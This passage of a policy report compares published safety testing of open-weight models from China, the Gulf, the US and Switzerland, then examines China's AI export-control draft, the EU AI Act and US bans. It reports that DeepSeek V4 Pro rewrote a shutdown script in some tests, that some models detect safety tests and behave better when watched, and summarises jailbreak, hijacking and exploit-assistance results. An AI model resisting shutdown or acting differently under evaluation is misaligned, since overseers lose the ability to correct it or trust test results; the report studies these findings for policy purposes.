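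The third, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), did cover safeguards, with mixed results. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June. It refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

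None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. Automated attempts to find new attacks took longer to succeed against it than against other open-weight models, but not as long as against closed American models. Z.AI itself had published no results for hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards.

The comparison of safeguards put open-weight models at a disadvantage. CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without extra filters, while the American models, all closed, ran with their providers' filters on. The results fairly compare what a user can get from each model, but they can't show whether Z.AI trained its model less carefully than OpenAI or simply lost the benefit of filters by publishing the weights.

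The government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the model's weights. They asked K3 to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but the result suggests that K3 could attack a small, poorly protected company without human help once it had initial access.

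K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out the attack. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure the models' full ability, so this evaluation doesn't compare the two countries' safeguards. It does show that K3 would help with offensive hacking, and Moonshot released the model after two governments had said so publicly.

In an August 2026 commentary, the American think tank CNAS (2026) cited CAISI's five reports on Chinese models and called the models' safeguards "consistently weak". The evidence is thinner than that suggests, because two of the five evaluations did not test refusals, the one on K3 covered only hacking, and GLM-5.2 did rather well against hijacking and public jailbreaks. The commentary also urges the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers, so its author is not a neutral judge of the results.

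### Chinese tests

Chinese testers have reached similar conclusions about several of the weaknesses. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to evaluate the August 2026 version of V4 Pro. The fee didn't depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not review or veto them. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its April predecessor, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The assessment came out in November, three months after the version it covers.

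Concordia found that the new version was much safer than its predecessor and had weaker dangerous abilities than the strongest open and closed models in all five areas tested. But jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters raised its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the type of risk. In tests of whether the model would allow a shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without filters and 12% with them.

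Because Concordia tested the same model both ways, differences in funding, nationality or ability can't explain the gap. People who download V4 Pro get the less protected version. FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called the model's built-in safeguards brittle, according to Stan's article. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October a Chinese safety group found DeepSeek's latest model better controlled than earlier versions but still able to disable software meant to shut it down.

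The Chinese state has tested models too, but has published fewer details. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank whose president promoted open source in Geneva, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", which leaves two in a worse category. Most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, so customers can't use them to avoid the worst models, and careless developers have little to fear from them.

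The Shanghai AI Laboratory is more open about its findings. It worked with Concordia on a framework that sets limits for dangerous abilities, and in July 2025 it published a study of about 20 Chinese and Western models. Import AI, an American newsletter, described the findings as similar to those of Western laboratories. The laboratory is one of the state-backed organisations with the clearest non-commercial motives, so its safety work is some evidence against the worry about influence.

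The study set two thresholds for each type of risk, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for conducting AI research without human control. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. DeepSeek's new policy refers to red lines from version 2.0 of the framework, so a commercial company is now using safety work that a state laboratory helped to produce.

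But studying other developers' models differs from testing one's own before release. Researchers also get credit for publishing such a study but would lose credit by holding back a model. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform regularly tests leading models for misuse and loss of control, but it is likewise most useful for tracking models after launch.

### Falcon, K2 Think and Apertus

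The Gulf institutes' reports mostly describe their models' abilities, with little on dangerous uses. TII built Falcon 40B largely from web text and blocked a list of sites to exclude pornography and other unwanted material. Its documentation warned that the model would reproduce stereotypes and biases common online, and advised users to add guardrails before building a product on it. TII did not report testing whether the model could help with weapons or hacking. TII had some excuse in 2023, because a model of Falcon's ability was unlikely to help an expert much.

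MBZUAI and G42 published more about K2 Think in September 2025. Their report groups the safety tests into four areas, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Area | K2 Think's score |
|---|---|
| Keeping to safe behaviour over a long conversation | 0.89 |
| Refusing high-risk requests | 0.83 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.72 |
| Cybersecurity and protecting data | 0.56 |

The average is 0.75. The developers deserve credit for publishing a weak score alongside the good ones. But these tests measure how the model responds to prompts, and provide little evidence of what someone could do with it after retraining.

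Switzerland's Apertus is a useful comparison because it is publicly funded and fully open but has little to do with rivalry between great powers. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. The team removed toxic text and personal data from the training material, excluded websites that had opted out, and ran standard tests for bias, toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. Its safety record is therefore broadly similar to K2 Think's. This similarity may reflect how universities work more than either government's wish for influence, since both teams used public benchmarks that any academic group could afford.

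### American companies that give models away

American companies did not neglect testing in their best-documented open-weight releases, which suggests that openness alone doesn't make developers careless. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, for example, was more demanding than anything a Chinese or Gulf developer is known to have published for its own open model.

Meta also looked for dangerous abilities before it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In one study, 62 of its employees attempted simulated cyberattacks with and without the model's help. In another, pairs of participants spent six hours planning fictional biological or chemical attacks. Neither study found that the model gave people a significant advantage over using the internet alone. Studies with people are expensive, but they are a more direct test of whether a model helps attackers than multiple-choice exams are.

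In 2025, Google used an exam to test Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics and found it to be low. For Nemotron-4 340B in 2024, Nvidia ran an automated search for weaknesses, tested the model for unsafe content and had people try to provoke harmful answers.

Nvidia sells chips and Meta sells advertising, so neither depended on charging for the model it tested. Their testing suggests that a developer can have reasons to do safety work even if nobody pays for the model. But both are huge companies with shareholders, other customers and a lot to lose in court, and a public institute may lack these.

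| Developer and model | Main funder | Published risk tests before or at release | Built-in safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Investors, customers | Copies retrained for biology and hacking | Refusals; some biology data removed |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Advertising revenue | Trials with people on cyber, biological and chemical attacks | Refusals |
| Google, Gemma 3 | Company revenue | Weapons-related knowledge | Refusals; unsafe data removed |
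| Nvidia, Nemotron-4 340B | Chip revenue | Automated attacks, human red-teaming | Refusals |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Founder's hedge fund | No detailed results until eight months later | Refusals, easily jailbroken |
| Z.AI, GLM-5.2 | Shareholders, customers | No safeguard results from the developer | Refusals, weaker on biology than American models |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Investors, customers | Hacking tests by two foreign governments | Did not prevent exploit development |
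| TII, Falcon 40B | Abu Dhabi government | None on weapons or hacking | Pornography and other unwanted sites excluded |
| MBZUAI and G42, K2 Think | Abu Dhabi government, G42 | Refusals, jailbreaks, data protection | Refusals |
| Swiss institutions, Apertus | Swiss government | Bias, toxicity, harmful requests | Refusals; toxic text and personal data removed |

Since release, outsiders have found ways round the safeguards of American, Chinese and Gulf models alike.

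### Safety grades

Wider assessments also rate some American and Chinese developers similarly. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Z.AI and DeepSeek all got a D, and Alibaba got a D–. Z.AI and DeepSeek had both improved from an F in July.

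Meta, an American commercial company, also received a low grade, so it is hard to attribute the low Chinese grades to state influence. Openness doesn't explain all the low grades either, because xAI received one and keeps its newest models closed. The index also covers governance and planning for extreme risks, so a company can have a low grade overall and still have tested a particular model well, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. The index did not grade TII or MBZUAI, the developers for which a comparison of motives would be most useful.

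The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing or updating fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But it says these frameworks "have weak teeth", and some lack numerical limits, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. DeepSeek's policy has some of the same faults, so they aren't unique to Chinese developers.

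### What else could explain the differences

A developer has less reason to run an expensive weapons test on a weak model. That may explain Falcon 40B and perhaps Apertus, but it is a poor excuse for Z.AI, which published no safeguard results for what was probably the world's most capable open-weight model. Moonshot's K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss had similar hacking scores, but Moonshot is not known to have run anything like OpenAI's worst-case test. Both companies are commercial and published their models' weights, so neither commercial motive nor openness explains the difference.

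**Budget.** The previous section roughly estimated that filtering, testing and specialist staff would cost $7 million to $18 million for a frontier model. Z.AI's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI, so all of this work would have taken 7–17% of it. For Google, the same work would take a negligible share of revenue. But a lack of money is unlikely to explain the limited testing at TII, which is well funded.

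DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023, whereas Google and Meta had large security and research teams long before they released language models. DeepSeek's progress from a late report on R1 to outside testing and a formal policy seems partly due to the young company gaining experience. But it also coincided with new investors, more capable models and more attention from governments, any of which could have prompted the change.

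Companies test for the risks their governments ask about. The Future of Life Institute's December index credits Chinese companies with practices that domestic rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Such rules could lead a company to spend heavily on safety without testing whether its models would help someone make biological weapons.

Outsiders cannot count all the safety work that takes place. DeepSeek's evaluation, for example, is unpublished, and CAICT's results are anonymous. The Gulf institutes may also have private tests. A comparison of published work therefore favours companies that benefit from publishing.

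Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research found this in Chinese models. Concordia often saw signs of it in its shutdown tests and advises caution about those results. Scores also vary widely among Chinese companies with similar motives. On the security company F5's scale of resistance to attacks, MiniMax's M2 scored about 80 and various Qwen models scored in the 60s and 70s, compared with 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. F5's *Chinese open weight AI models* concludes that neither a model's provider nor its capability reliably predicts its resistance. F5 sells protection against such attacks, but its scores are evidence against treating Chinese models as a single group.

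### Motive, openness or neither

The record does not show that seeking influence makes developers more or less careful. American companies published more testing for dangerous abilities than the publicly funded institutes in Abu Dhabi and Switzerland, as one would expect if commercial motives encouraged safety. But DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot are also commercial, and they released much more capable models with little published testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which doesn't need to sell anything, did some of the most thorough public work on safety in China. Nationality and corporate experience could explain the pattern at least as well as motive does, and there are too few state-funded developers to tell which explanation is right.

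There is evidence that open release leaves a model less protected, because anyone who downloads it can run it without filters. V4 Pro resisted shutdown more than three times as often without filters as with them. There is no good evidence that developers test less because they intend to publish the weights. OpenAI did an extra test on gpt-oss because it planned to publish the weights, and DeepSeek now promises additional checks for open models.

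A fairer test of motive would compare models of similar ability under identical conditions. CAISI or Concordia could download K2 Horizon, gpt-oss and a comparable model from a Chinese company, run all three without filters, and retrain each with the same data and computing budget. The weights are public, so the testers would not need the developers' permission.

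## Whether governments supply the check that customers do not

Outside testers can show that a model is dangerous, but stopping its developer from publishing the weights takes legal power, which the developer's own government has. China's government has reasons to want that power, since it fears cyberattacks at home and embarrassment abroad. In October 2026 it began requiring companies to register before sending certain AI technology overseas, but the published rules don't require them to show that their models are safe.

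### Registration at home

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow the government's Interim Measures for such services. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures don't cover a company or institute that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer that only posted weights on Hugging Face for foreigners to download would therefore seem not to have to register.

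Most leading developers also run chatbots in China, so they do register, but the tests mainly cover content. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers. None specifically covers helping someone make a pathogen or break into a network. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of those it ought to refuse. The standard also expects a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, which is only a deployment safeguard.

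Developers comply so thoroughly on the subjects the government cares about most that the political restrictions remain in the downloaded weights. Beijing can evidently get private companies to train a particular behaviour into their models, but it hasn't made the same demand about biology or hacking.

Chinese cybersecurity bodies came closer to addressing the problem in September 2025, when they published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. (DeepSeek's policy cites a different framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.) They warned that flaws in an open-source model can spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. They also discussed weapons knowledge and loss of control. But the framework is only guidance. Developers face no penalty for ignoring it and don't have to pass a test before publishing weights.

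### The July talks and the October announcement

Chinese officials, led by the Ministry of Commerce, began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same month, so the officials had a recent example of a government treating a model as a strategic asset.

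Reuters reported on the talks on 7 July. Officials were also considering making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.AI) about limiting foreign downloads of their weights. Foreign customers could still have used the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Limiting downloads would have helped safety by keeping deployment safeguards in place, but officials were apparently concerned about losing valuable technology. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, while the government was still deciding.

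On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports (Ministry of Commerce, 2026, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, Announcement No. 48). Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries invited comments on the draft until 15 November.

The registration duty took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or hands control of it to a foreign owner. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

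An account linked to the state broadcaster then explained which large models the draft covers. Stan reports three thresholds, any of which would apparently be enough: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The rules would also restrict models of any size trained on what China classes as "important data" and ban exports of models trained on "core data". The two data rules protect Chinese secrets and have little to do with how foreign users might use a model.

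On 22 October, six days after the announcement, the same account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that this changed little in practice, because people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, so the licensing terms could still change.

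### What would happen to a successor to Kimi K3

If Moonshot built a successor to Kimi K3 with the same 2.8 trillion weights, it would exceed the draft's 2 trillion threshold and Moonshot would need a licence to export it. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's tests in July, so a better model would probably also count as one of the world's top ten.

The licence would be easier or harder to get depending on how Moonshot wants to reach foreign users. The table follows the commerce ministry's explanation, which Xinhua reported on the day of the announcement, except for the third row, which is an inference from the ministry's general rule.

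| Route to foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Moonshot's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
| Private licence to a foreign cloud provider | Ordinary licence |
| Publishing the weights | Automatic licence or similar |
| Further copying of weights already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry's spokesperson said the simplified procedures would let companies export almost as soon as they file. Moonshot could therefore file once and publish the model, after which the controls would no longer apply to those weights.

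Moonshot would apparently have to apply in the ordinary way to license the weights privately to a single American cloud provider, and under China's existing export rules officials consider national security when they review such applications. Yet that provider could run filters, keep records and delete the model if something went wrong. This is the wrong way round for safety, because a public release of the weights, which nobody can reverse, would get the lighter procedure.

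The arrangement makes more sense as a way to gain influence, because it would speed up the exports most likely to win the government friends and a say in technical rules. The spokesperson said the simplified procedures were meant to support open-source innovation, and promised extra help with exports for joint projects among members of WAICO, the cooperation body China launched in July. Companies could also get automatic licences when they take part in setting international standards, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

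Moonshot has already done nearly what this example describes by publishing the weights of its highly ranked K3.1 Pro while the registration duty was in force. It is unclear whether Moonshot had registered, because the broadcaster's account named only DeepSeek and MiniMax.

### Whether the process tests safety

The registration form has questions about the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value of the technology. The announcement doesn't mention test results or safeguards. Several of the form's questions have no useful answer for weights that anyone can download, since the recipient could be anyone and the price is zero.

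The thresholds are also a poor guide to danger. If Moonshot filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, its model would have the same number of weights and need the same licence. A model can drop out of the global top ten when better ones appear, yet be no less useful to an attacker.

The computing threshold of 10^26 operations is also high. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so reaching the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours, or a little over $200 million at $3 an hour. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate a similar cost for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026. A cheaper model could stay below all three thresholds and still be quite dangerous.

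The draft deals with safety most directly in its rules on hacking. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said attackers could use such technology against China's critical infrastructure, defence industry and government systems, and that it could endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that models such as Anthropic's Mythos have made Beijing worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks. In September Beijing also set up a dialogue with Washington on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The government's fear of misuse therefore seems genuine.

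General-purpose models such as Kimi K3 can now do much of what a specialised hacking tool does. Officials would have to stop most leading releases if they applied the ban to every model that could write malware, and the promise of automatic licences suggests they don't intend to. But if the ban covered only specialised tools, an attacker could download a general-purpose model instead.

Beijing has the power to ask for more. He notes that it forced Meta to cancel a $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up, as part of a wider effort to keep technology and talent from leaving China. Officials could use the registration form to require the results of a worst-case test like OpenAI's. They would need people able to judge the results and would have to accept that some popular models would come out later or not at all.

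### When Beijing might restrict more

Kotasthane and colleagues predict that China will begin restricting its open models around late 2028, but only after three changes, which they expect roughly in sequence. First, the hundreds of Chinese developers would shrink to between five and eight large ones, few enough for officials to coordinate. Second, foreign users would come to depend on Chinese cloud services, so that they would pay for access if free downloads stopped. Third, open models from other countries would already be keeping American companies' prices down, so further Chinese releases would do little more to lower them.

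In the paper's account, the government restricts open models when openness no longer benefits it. The paper mentions security worries as one source of pressure for restrictions, but none of the three changes involves models becoming more dangerous. Restrictions timed this way could come years after the release of the first model that should have stayed private.

The paper, published in August, also describes four forms the restrictions might take. Companies might sell hosted access for six months before they publish weights. They might need a commercial licence to deploy their most capable models abroad, while smaller models stay free. They might publish the weights but hold back the parts that let a model use tools and act. Finally, WAICO members might get better access than other countries.

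October's draft includes milder versions of two of these ideas: a capability threshold and easier terms for WAICO members. These mechanisms therefore appeared about two years earlier than forecast, but so far they restrict very little. Compliance Week similarly sees little evidence of a halt and calls open-weight release the hardest decision for Beijing, since open weights are China's most successful way of spreading its technology abroad.

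Some of these restrictions would improve safety even if their purpose was to make money. A six-month delay would give defenders time to fix software flaws. A model without its tools for taking action would be harder to use for automated hacking, though a skilled attacker could build replacements.

According to the paper, restrictions probably wouldn't give China much leverage if developers elsewhere could fill the gap within months. Any safety benefit would be just as short-lived.

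### Gulf governments as owners and regulators

In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the governments that pay for the models also write the rules for them. The UAE's 2024 AI charter has 12 principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight. Saudi Arabia has published ethics principles and separate guidelines on generative AI. Neither country's principles require developers to test for dangerous abilities before publishing weights. The data and AI authority that issued the Saudi principles also developed ALLaM, so it would be regulating its own model.

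These governments hardly need a law, because they can attach conditions to their funding. Requiring TII and MBZUAI to publish a worst-case test with every release would be a cheap way for Abu Dhabi to stand out from better-known Chinese competitors. The limited testing both institutes have published suggests that nobody in government has yet insisted on such a test.

### Europe as a demanding adopter

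If the sponsoring government doesn't demand safeguards, the governments that adopt its models might. They have a better reason to do so than most private customers, because they have to deal with the harm that misuse does to their residents. They also have some bargaining power even if they pay nothing, because a developer seeking influence wants them to like its models.

The European Union has gone furthest in using this power. Its AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, unless the model has "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August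 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft. On the same assumptions as before, it corresponds to about $20 million of computing, so a model that cost $200 million to train would almost certainly exceed it. The largest K2 Horizon model is probably below it. That model uses about 23 billion of its 375 billion weights for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so MBZUAI would have needed about 72 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, but the developers with the clearest non-commercial motives may escape the strictest duties because their models are smaller.

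A publicly funded institute that earns nothing from its model also has less to lose from a fine than Moonshot, which hopes to share hosting revenue that could come partly from Europe. The institute mainly risks its reputation, and the Commission might struggle to collect a fine from it.

A developer can also exclude the EU from its licences, as Baidu and MiniMax did with some of theirs in November. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market takes on the developer's duties. But the developer doesn't have to add any safeguards, and an attacker can still download the weights and use them against a European hospital.

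### American bans

American politicians have concentrated on keeping Chinese models out. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to remove and stop buying DeepSeek products and other companies' products developed with DeepSeek, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). The order dates from July but became public in October. The department cited data protection and the risk of malware, according to Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

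The bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to all AI from foreign adversaries. Agencies could make exceptions only with approval from Congress and the White House budget office, according to MeriTalk. Congress had not passed the bill when the order came out, as the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) shows. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

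The fullest case for bans is a joint report that the Republican chairmen of two House committees published on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). After a seven-month investigation, they concluded that China is deliberately distributing open-weight models to make other countries dependent on it. They cite, among other evidence, researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote about combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Like Liu Shaoshan's essay, the researchers' writing doesn't show that officials ordered any release.

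The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen fear that AI models will be harder to remove because a company can rename a model and build it into other products.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and testing Chinese models systematically. These steps could protect the agencies and companies that follow them from hidden faults, but they would do much less about misuse by outsiders. The chairmen say that anyone can strip the safeguards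 from Z.AI's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool, running on a DeepSeek model, to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. A procurement ban wouldn't have stopped the attacker, who didn't need a federal contract to use the model.

A ban on every model from a particular country also gives the developer no reason to improve. In the earlier worked example, an open-weight developer left out a safeguard because it would gain 1 from adding it and lose 3, partly from lost adoption. Suppose some governments, whose adoption is worth 3 to the developer, would use the model only if it had the safeguard. The developer would then gain 4 and lose 3, so it would add the safeguard. If those governments refuse the model either way, the gain is still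 1 and the developer still leaves the safeguard out.

The recommended systematic testing could work more like a condition for adoption than a ban, provided that good results influenced which models governments chose. An agency could publish a standard for how well a model's safeguards must survive retraining, apply it to American and Chinese models alike, and share the results with governments that haven't yet chosen a model. The US government might still keep Chinese models out of its own systems because of espionage. But a ministry in Kenya or Indonesia could use the results to choose the safer of two free models, which would give a developer that wanted the ministry's goodwill a reason to do well on the tests.
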